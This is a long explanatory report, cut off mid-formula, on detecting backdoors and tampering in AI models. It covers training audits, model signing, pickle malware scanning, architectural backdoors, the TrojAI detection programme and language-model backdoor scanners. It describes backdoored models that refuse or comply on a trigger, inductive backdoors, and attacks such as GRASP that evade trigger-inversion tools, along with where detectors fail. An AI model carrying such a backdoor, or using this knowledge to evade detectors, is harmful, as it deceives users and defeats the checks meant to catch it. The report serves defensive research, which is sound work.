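*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to catch backdoors by checking individual training steps. It is designed for insider threats, where the trainer is an engineer and the auditor is perhaps a supervisor. Both start from the same checkpoint. The trainer performs one step and reports the new weights, the batch of data and the settings. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer or last few layers, then measures the distance between the two sets of weights. If the distance exceeds a threshold based on honest runs, the auditor rejects the step.

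Updating only the last layer saves time and keeps the comparison valid. Training computes adjustments backwards from the output, so in a single step the last layer's adjustment is the same whether or not the earlier layers also change.

The researchers fine-tuned four small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, on poisoned data that the trainer claimed was clean. They tested two backdoors, one that made the model refuse legitimate requests and one that made it comply with dangerous ones. When only the last layer was checked, the distance rose clearly in three of the models once about 10% of a batch was poisoned. In the fourth, Llama 3.2, it rose clearly only when 50% was poisoned, but checking a few more layers made smaller amounts detectable. The method also caught a trainer who secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps.

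Checking a step was up to three times faster than training on it. Auditing every step would therefore add at least a third to the training time if training and auditing alternated on similar hardware. Auditors can check a random selection of steps instead, but they can't save much by checking several steps at once. In tests with up to four steps, errors built up in the layers the auditor had frozen, and detection got worse.

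These results are encouraging but hard to convert into a detection rate, because Seddik and colleagues report ratios of distances, not the share of attacks caught or honest steps wrongly rejected. The backdoors were also crude. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, the models refused 69% to 88% of prompts with the trigger, but also 15% to 46% of prompts without it, which ordinary testing would probably have found.

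The method assumes that the trainer and auditor have identical hardware, and it doesn't suit LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that doesn't change the last layer. The study didn't test it on pre-training, reinforcement learning or large models. A more basic limit is that the auditor only checks whether the trainer used the declared batch. If an outsider has poisoned that batch and the trainer declares it honestly, the step still passes.

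### Repeating a run exactly

Checks that allow for hardware differences can miss small changes. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for this allowance. Their software performs sums in one fixed order on every type of chip, which slows it down somewhat, and makes the chips round numbers and generate random values in the same way. It also keeps the training data in the same order regardless of how many machines share the work.

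They used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, and published the pre-training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single pre-training step on one ordinary machine, including an Apple computer, and should get exactly the same bits. If the original step had used even one undeclared document, the results would differ.

Repeating the whole run on one machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. If the volunteers repeat only a random 1% of the steps, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered steps, but a 1% chance of finding a single altered one. A commercial developer is also unlikely to publish its data and checkpoints, though it could give its own security team or a trusted outsider access to them.

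Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays. They report minimal overhead for the trainer on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and their method can be used to check whether a particular item was in the training data. They aim to stop researchers from making false claims about their experiments. If those claims involve large changes to the run, this is an easier problem than finding a few hundred poisoned documents.

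### Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the weights or data. In principle, this would remove the objection that an audit exposes secrets. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to define and prototype such proofs for training. The proofs are also slow to produce. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a proposal for auditing outsourced fine-tuning from sealed records and selective replay, lists one system that needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single LoRA step. At that rate, a thousand steps would take 34 to 69 hours.

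Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving a full training run takes too much computation to be practical for modern language models. In their method, the developer instead commits to a set of weights, the auditor then picks some test passages, and the developer proves how well those weights predict them. The parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights. The commitment stops the developer from substituting a better model for the test, but the proof doesn't show how the weights were produced. A backdoored model could pass if none of the passages contained the trigger.

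In hardware attestation, a processor with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which program it loaded, and others can check the signature. Banerjee and Aarne want a hardware-enforced check that a deployed model has the right weights, but they say verification during training needs more research. Even a flawless attestation of a training run would show only which program ran on which data, and the data could still be poisoned.

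It is unclear whether any frontier developer uses a proof of training. In their 2026 report on frontier developers, Banerjee and Aarne describe repeatable, externally auditable training runs as a promising research direction, which suggests that they weren't standard practice at the time. A company could be using such checks without saying so.

### Searching a verified dataset for triggers

Proof that a dataset is intact would make another test possible. Banerjee suggests running the whole dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the poisoned documents contain the backdoor's trigger, the model should react to it, revealing both the backdoor and the trigger. He doubts that companies would do this by default, because it would be expensive. Choi and colleagues assume that running a model on text takes a third as much compute as training on it, so the test would add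 at least a third to the compute used for the training run.

Evaluators may also need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Banerjee thinks this might be manageable, since only a few kinds are truly dangerous. The harder cases are inductive backdoors, where neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the data. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained a model on the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first.

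## How can a user check that a model is genuine and safe to load?

Someone who downloads a model rarely gets the training records needed to check how the developer made it. They can still find out who published the files and whether anyone has changed them since. They can also mostly avoid files that run malware when opened, but none of these steps shows how the model will behave.

Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, to run on its own computers. The downloaded folder contains the weights, settings and a few scripts.

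### Hashes and signatures

A user can first hash the weights and compare the result with the hash on the developer's website. A match rules out a download that was damaged or altered on the way. But an attacker who controls the website can replace the hash along with the file. If the developer also signs the weights, the attacker would need the developer's private key to forge the signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process with four steps:

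1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, which confirms who signed the manifest.
4. The software then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

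Publishers who don't want to guard a private key for years can use Sigstore, a public signing service described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and a Sigstore service called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The publisher's software signs the manifest with the key, and Sigstore records the event in a public log called Rekor. To verify the model, the user enters the account they expect to have signed it, and their software checks the certificate, the signature and the log entry. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one settings file from a signed copy of IBM's Granite model made verification fail.

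The user has to know which account should have signed a model, because a stranger's signature can also be valid. In May 2026, a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the impostor copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thought someone had almost certainly inflated the figure. The impostor could have signed the files from their own account, and a user who checked only that the signature was valid would not have detected the counterfeit.

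### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves where a model came from but doesn't show how it will behave. If nobody noticed 250 poisoned documents in the developer's web crawl, the company's signature check would still succeed, because the company has exactly the file the developer released.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, accepts this limit. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, the paper recommends signing the model as soon as it exists and verifying it again just before loading. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so the signature doesn't protect against earlier tampering, though the company may have other controls for that.

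Signing still removes one large risk. If users check signatures properly, a hacked or dishonest model library can't alter a model without detection.

### How many models have signatures?

Adoption of model signing is patchy. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model library, Kaggle, has tried signing models automatically when people upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as a prototype and an experiment, so it isn't clear how many Kaggle models are signed. There also seems to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face.

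Even when a model is signed, users may not check the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that verification is still manual when servers download a model to run it. However, Red Hat ships a tool that can check the signature before the model starts.

### Compressed copies

A small company may not have the hardware to run a large model at full precision, so it would probably download a quantized copy. Quantizing a model means rounding its weights to fewer bits, often four instead of sixteen. A third party usually does the rounding and publishes the result. The new file has a new hash, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but its signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a dishonest third party could add one before signing.

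One remedy is for someone else to repeat the rounding and check whether they get the same file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for quantized models. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them. But none recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings, so none met the paper's standard for independent checking.

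It is still possible to reproduce the files. In a trial on four repositories of Qwen models, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main four-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every machine they tested and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. llama.cpp, the most widely used quantizing program, doesn't turn this setting on by default.

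A statistical comparison is a poor substitute for an exact match. Liu and Tsai's comparison couldn't distinguish scattered tampering from harmless rounding differences if the tampering affected less than about 0.2% of the weights, which is 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. It also missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match shows only that the third party rounded the weights honestly, so if the original model had a backdoor, the copy may have it too.

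### Bills of materials and build attestations

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds items such as training datasets, the base model and known limitations. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an AI bill of materials should contain. The guidance is voluntary, but according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), parallel obligations under the EU AI Act will be binding once they take effect.

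The company would probably find the list only about half complete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to build CycloneDX lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. The section on the model itself, which covers topics such as training data, evaluation and limitations, averaged under 20%. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and just 211 lists contained a meaningful description of the model. Because the researchers generated the lists themselves, these figures measure how much information publishers make available. Far fewer publishers may issue lists of their own.

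The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is true. A bill of materials is probably most useful after something goes wrong. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned data, a company can search its bills of materials for every model that used it, provided the models' publishers listed the dataset.

A build attestation records how a file was made, unlike a bill of materials, which records what went into it. The build system signs the record, which makes it harder to fake later. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for software, in which the SLSA framework defines what the record should cover and the in-toto standard supplies the format. The record should cover who ran the build, the instructions and settings they used, and the hashes of everything the build depended on.

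Researchers have begun to adapt the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to AI models. Erfan and colleagues describe two such tools. AIBoMGen creates a signed bill of materials during training, and Atlas records a model's history using secure hardware and a public log. A user would learn more from these records than from a list written after training.

### Files that can run code

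The next danger is that opening the model will run an attacker's program. The risk depends mainly on the file format. Pickle, the traditional format for models written in Python, stores instructions for rebuilding the model. Those instructions can call almost any function on the user's computer, including one that runs system commands.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this possibility. A safetensors file contains a short header describing the weights, followed by the raw numbers. GGUF files also follow a fixed layout for data. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* warns that some files for Keras, another programming library, can run code, as pickle files can.

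Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on its site, used by tens of thousands of models, but pickle is still in use. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure excludes older repositories, so the two don't directly measure a decline, but they suggest that newer models use pickle much less.

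*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 98.7% of repositories kept their old PyTorch files after converting them to safetensors. The company should therefore make sure its software loads the safetensors version.

If only a pickle file is available, a restricted loader can refuse to call any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, now does this by default. But legitimate models sometimes need other functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Some library maintainers respond by switching the protection off. PickleBall instead works out which functions each library's models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in the researchers' test and loaded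 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. This is safer than switching the protection off, but if the test set is typical, about a fifth of users' harmless models would still fail to load.

Even if the weights file is safe, other files in the folder can contain malware. In the fake OpenAI repository, the malware was in a separate script, which a user had to run.

### How well do file scanners work?

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site scans every file whenever someone changes a repository. A file with no result may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed, so the absence of a warning doesn't mean the file passed. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several libraries and found active, documented scanning only at Hugging Face.

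Qin and colleagues tested four pickle scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The false alarm and miss rates in the table cover only the files each scanner finished scanning. The last column is calculated from those rates but also counts unfinished scans as failures.

| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | False alarms | Misses | Malicious files caught, of 92 |
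|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 76 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 84 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 82 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 92 |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged every malicious file it could scan but failed to scan about eight others, so a user should treat a failed scan as a warning. Fickling flagged nearly every file, so its alarms barely help a user tell malicious files from safe ones.

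DITTO does better because it looks at what a file does with a suspicious function and asks a language model whether that use is normal. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the others. The result depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, which Qin and colleagues describe as obvious demonstrations that would do no real harm. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The researchers assembled the test set themselves and wrote two of the attacks in it, so DITTO may do worse on files its designers have never seen.

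In a library of 10,000 files, ten of them malicious, DITTO's rates would produce about 70 false alarms and ten real ones. PickleScan's rates would produce almost 2,900 false alarms. Among recent, popular models on Hugging Face, Qin and colleagues found 21 pickle files labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with results, were labelled "caution". Users who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

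None of these tools looks for learned backdoors, which need a different kind of scanner.

### Hidden changes to the architecture

A model's architecture is the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output. An attacker can add a hidden branch that stays inactive until a trigger appears and then overrides the normal result. Unlike a backdoor learned in training, this branch is in principle visible to someone who reads the architecture.

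An architectural backdoor is also harder to remove by training than an ordinary one, because retraining changes the weights but leaves the extra branch in place. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), describes an experiment on image classifiers in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained the model on clean data. The architectural backdoor kept an attack success rate of 96.2%, while an ordinary backdoor's rate fell below 2%.

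The obvious defence is to inspect the model's structure for parts that shouldn't be there. Software can do this automatically and may catch a simple extra branch. In a study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. Removing little-used parts of the network can disable simple backdoors, but those spread over several layers often survive. A mathematical proof that no harmful branch exists would be stronger, but current methods can't handle large models. Childress and colleagues conclude that practical defences "remain elusive".

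Where to look for tampering depends on the file format. An ONNX file contains both the architecture and the weights, so an attacker can hide a branch in it. A safetensors file contains no architecture, which must come from the user's own software or from scripts in the repository, which are a risk. A compromised compiler can also add a branch after the developer has finished, so the change appears only in the final file and not in the source code.

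There are signs of such branches outside the laboratory, but no confirmed attack. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the security company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues of all kinds. Some of these were possible architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues treat these as suspicions, because no public analysis has shown that anyone could activate the branches.

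### When the user sees only an online service

A customer of an online service never receives the model file, so they can't hash it or verify its signature. The provider might be running a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or an attacker might have swapped the model without the provider noticing.

If the weights are public, the customer can compare the service with a trusted copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to both and tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. With about ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across several kinds of alteration. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Quantizing a model also changes its answers,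 so a difference isn't necessarily a sign of malice.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that such tests struggle to detect subtle substitutions when they use only the text of the answers. The probabilities the model gives to each word are better evidence, but many services don't reveal them. Either kind of comparison would also miss a backdoor unless the customer happened to include its trigger in a prompt.

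Hardware attestation avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's answers. The server's processor signs a hash of the weights it loaded, and the customer compares that hash with the one the developer published. The comparison is exact, so there is no statistical error rate to estimate. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the attested program is the one answering. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash without releasing the weights, so that customers could at least check that the provider hadn't replaced the model.

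### Does one model derive from another?

Fine-tuning changes a model's hash, so a hash can't show that two models are related. A publisher may also leave the base model out of the bill of materials, or lie about it. This matters when someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model and its users need to find the versions that may have inherited it.

Someone with access to the weights of two models can test for similarities that would be very unlikely if the models had started from separate random weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models in *Independence Tests for Language Models* and correctly identified every related pair. Their method still worked when one of the models had been trained much further.

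Tests that use only a model's answers make more mistakes. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared the answers of models suspected of being related with those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, they found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches they reported were correct. That is accurate enough to choose which models to investigate, but not to prove that a particular publisher copied a model.

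Neither result shows that a derived model has inherited a backdoor, since further training may have weakened it. The weight test can also miss contamination passed on through training text. If a developer trains a new model from scratch on text written by a compromised one, the new model may pick up a hidden preference, but the test will probably classify the two models as unrelated because they have separate starting weights.

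## What did the US TrojAI programme learn about detecting backdoors?

Signatures and file scanners can't find a backdoor that a model has learned, so someone has to examine the model itself. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, was the largest public test of tools that do this. The best detectors found most backdoors in small models that resembled ones they had already seen. They were less reliable on unfamiliar models, and the two detection rounds on large language models gave opposite results.

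### How the test worked

IARPA invited research teams to apply in 2019, and work began the next year. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the programme as meant to simulate the situation of a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and has no control over how it was trained. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. According to NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, the test rounds began with image classifiers in 2020, moved to text classifiers in 2021 and reached large language models in 2024. Rounds in between covered object detectors, malware detectors and agents that play simple games.

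For a typical round, NIST published a training set of clean and backdoored models and kept two other sets secret. It ran the software that teams submitted on the first secret set, using machines with no network connection, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. It used the second secret set to check whether teams had merely tuned their software to the first.

The triggers varied with the task. In an image round, the trigger might be a coloured polygon stuck on a traffic sign, or a filter that tinted the whole picture. In a text round, it was a word or phrase. One game-playing agent normally avoided lava, but walked into it after seeing five squares of lava arranged in a cross.

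The programme eventually adopted the AUC as its main score. This is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.93 would then catch about 67% of backdoored models at a false positive rate of 5%. If backdoored models are rare, most of its alarms would be false.

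### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. The analyst starts with a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored and computes statistics for each layer of each model, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. The analyst then trains an ordinary machine-learning classifier to recognise which combinations of these statistics are associated with backdoors. To check a new model, the analyst computes the same statistics, and the classifier returns the probability that the model is backdoored.

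For example, suppose a trigger makes an image classifier label any picture as a stop sign. The model's last layer has one row of weights for each label, and the stop-sign row must respond to every kind of picture containing the trigger. A team at the University of California San Diego found that this usually leaves that row with abnormally large positive weights. Adding up the weights in each row and looking for an outlier can therefore expose the backdoor.

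*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a simple classifier directly to a model's weights. A network's hidden neurons can be in any order without affecting what it does, so the same position in two models may hold unrelated weights. Sorting each layer's weights by size helps with models trained from scratch. It raised the detection AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten-digit classifiers from another competition. But sorting also discards information about position, and in a TrojAI round whose models were built from pre-trained ones, it lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.0 to 0.80.

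Weight analysis is fast. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute analysed all the models in each of six rounds in under an hour, though a seventh round took 34 hours. The main drawback is that the analyst needs many labelled models similar to the suspect one. The method also gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, without a trigger that anyone can test.

### Trigger inversion

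Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the basic procedure goes like this:

1. Take some clean pictures of one class, such as stop signs, and pick a wrong label that a backdoor might give them.
2. Add the same small patch to every picture and measure how strongly the model favours the wrong label.
3. Calculate how a change to each pixel of the patch would affect that measurement, adjust the patch accordingly, and repeat while keeping the patch small.
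4. Try other pairs of classes and labels.
5. Flag the model if an unusually small patch makes it mislabel nearly all the pictures.

This takes much more computing than weight analysis. A model with 100 classes has 9,900 possible pairs. A team led by Purdue University made scanning 62% to 99% quicker than with two earlier tools by concentrating on the labels whose patches were shrinking fastest. Object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture, were harder still to scan. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. The team's ODSCAN tool cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

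Text posed a different problem because words, unlike pixel colours, can't be changed gradually. The team's PICCOLO tool therefore represents the unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which it can adjust in small steps. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most probable words. PICCOLO achieved an AUC of around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 text models.

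### Which method held up as models grew?

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they report no score. The research teams that developed the methods also wrote the chapters on them.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
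| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
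| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The last column is a loose category. For example, the method used on the game-playing agents measured how sensitive an agent's decisions were to what it saw, without reconstructing a trigger.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models, and that trigger inversion was arguably more successful as models grew. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and type of trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as model size increased. They attribute this to large models having room to spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small model needs bigger changes that are easier to spot. A larger model also produces more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples, which may account for some of the decline.

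However, model size doesn't explain the differences between rounds well. The question-answering models of August 2023 were about 570 megabytes each, nearly twice the size of the object detectors of February 2023. Weight analysis scored 0.97 on the question-answering models and at most 0.75 on the object detectors.

Variety in architectures and datasets may matter more. The linear method scored 0.96 on the August 2022 object detectors, which came in two architectures and used a single dataset. The February 2023 round had three architectures and several datasets, and the method's score fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Trigger inversion's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

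Detection can be easier when an attacker has fine-tuned a public model, because most of the weights barely change and comparing them with the clean original can reveal the tampering. NIST trained models from scratch where it could, partly to prevent detectors from using this comparison. A buyer with a trustworthy copy of the original may therefore detect backdoors more reliably than some of these scores suggest.

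Trigger inversion depends on the trigger being small and consistent. It can work poorly when triggers resemble ordinary data or when several triggers lead to the same label. Attackers can also design backdoors to resist it. Researchers in the programme showed this with GRASP, an attack that evaded inversion tools relying on gradual adjustment.

### Natural Trojans

Some models have weaknesses that look like backdoors although nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues call these natural Trojans. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Someone who discovers this shortcut can exploit it much as they would a planted trigger.

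Natural Trojans are a serious problem for trigger inversion, because the search may find a patch that works without showing whether anyone planted the weakness. The patch's success rate isn't enough to tell. ODSCAN reports that some patches fool clean object detectors more than 50% of the time, while a reconstruction of a real trigger often works only 50% to 70% of the time.

The Purdue-led team built a tool called Ex-Ray to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. It compares the internal features that normally distinguish two classes with the features that a suspected trigger changes. If these are largely the same, the trigger is probably natural. Suppose two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses. A patch that makes the model mistake Alex for Brian by changing his nose exploits a real difference between them, but a yellow square with the same effect is more suspicious.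 Adding Ex-Ray to existing scanners improved their accuracy by 2% to 41%, depending on the scanner.

False positives were a problem throughout the programme, and many turned out to be ordinary classification errors. NIST tried to reduce them by making its models as accurate as it could and training them to resist deceptive inputs. Models from ordinary suppliers may not have been trained this way, so detectors could raise more false alarms on them than they did in the tests.

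A buyer choosing a model for a security camera has reason to reject one with either kind of weakness, since an intruder could exploit both. The distinction matters more to an investigator who wants to accuse the supplier of sabotage, because that requires evidence of intent, which trigger inversion can't provide. The same difficulty arose in the dispute over Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

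Reese and colleagues found that techniques developed for images often failed on text and took teams a lot of work to adapt. Even switching from one set of image classifiers to another could make detectors perform worse. NIST ran the detectors submitted to each of three successive image rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models they were built for but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. The Purdue-led team's detectors improved over time, and some of its last entries did well on two of the three rounds and reasonably well on the third.

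In one exception, a detector for game-playing agents scored 0.99 on the game it was developed for and, without adjustment, 0.98 on a new version with randomly placed lava. But the two games had much the same rules and aim. NIST warns on the leaderboard's website that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't measure a detector's general quality.

Some detectors had also overfitted, or memorised peculiarities of the training models. In the February 2021 round, three of the Purdue-led team's early submissions did very well on the published models and poorly on the secret ones, though later versions narrowed the gap. In the examples NIST examined, scores on the two secret sets were similar, so the teams don't seem to have gained much by submitting repeatedly and learning from the leaderboard.

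### Weakly installed backdoors

The programme's main scores come mostly from backdoors that worked fairly reliably. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a public collection of leftover models, includes some that NIST kept out of the rounds because their attack success rate was too low. The scores are therefore little evidence of whether detectors would find a backdoor that works only some of the time, which could still be useful to a patient attacker.

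Among the models that did qualify, stronger backdoors weren't consistently easier to find. In a September 2024 round on game-playing agents with a memory, detectors did slightly worse on models with a higher attack success rate. With more poisoned training data, detection accuracy fell from 88% to 78% in one question-answering round but rose from 62% to 94% in a round on network traffic. The network traffic figures come from only a few dozen results.

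These comparisons are weak evidence because many other things varied between models. For one image round, NIST estimated that its settings allowed about 900 million different models, and it had analysed around 300 of them.

### Are the old methods obsolete for language models?

Reese and colleagues write that today's large language models "make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". They cite the enormous number of possible inputs and newer attacks triggered by an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. But TrojAI ran only two detection rounds on such models, and the programme's largest language models had 9 billion weights.

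In the first, in April 2024, two teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00. The Purdue-led team used a tool called BAIT, which looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries possible first words and checks whether the model gives each following word an unusually high probability, whatever the prompt.

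The backdoors in this round were unusually easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given only "mercury" would produce the other two words. The secret test set also contained just 12 models. If six were clean, a scanner that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

NIST then made the backdoors subtler. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the model's response to it now varied. In one example, the model answered the question correctly and then went on to advertise a fictional product, often one it had made up to suit the question. In the second round, in October 2024, the secret set had 136 models and every detector scored below 0.6. BAIT relies on the response being a fixed sentence, which may be why it didn't repeat its earlier success.

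The older methods are largely obsolete, as claimed. In the BAIT team's own tests on 125 language models, five techniques adapted from earlier work averaged 0.61, against 0.98 for BAIT. Weight analysis also needs example models to learn from, and these are expensive to produce. NIST published 1,000 training models for its June 2020 image round, but only 12 and 11 for the two language-model rounds.

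Detection in language models may still be feasible. BAIT was practical to run on these models, and it also worked on three closed OpenAI models that the team had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The two rounds used only particular words or phrases as triggers, so they didn't test the abstract triggers that most worry Reese and colleagues. The October result is worrying because detectors did little better than chance once the model could respond in its own words, even though the triggers were still fixed.

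## How well do today's scanners find backdoors in language models?

Newer scanners have done better than the detectors in TrojAI's last round, at least on backdoors that researchers planted to test them. They find most backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, but are less reliable on other kinds. Most of these scanners also need something the user may not have, such as the original model or a good idea of what the attacker wanted. None of the tests described here included enough clean models to show that a scanner's alarms would be worth following up in a large public model library.

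### Microsoft's scanner

Trigger inversion in a language model has to search a huge number of possible phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that search by getting the model to repeat the data that poisoned it.

Language models memorise some of their training text. The backdoored models in this study repeated poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. On average, 42% to 95% of the text they produced in the scanner's first step contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

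The scanner also uses two signs that a phrase is a trigger. The first is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word in a prompt influences how the model processes the others. In a backdoored model, the parts of the trigger attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt gives them little weight. The second is a drop in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's possible outputs are. A model can start a poem about joy in many ways, but if a trigger makes it produce one fixed sentence, nearly all of that variety disappears.

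The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into short candidates, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score the model's reaction. Keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. Flag the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

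The score in step 3 for a candidate *x* is

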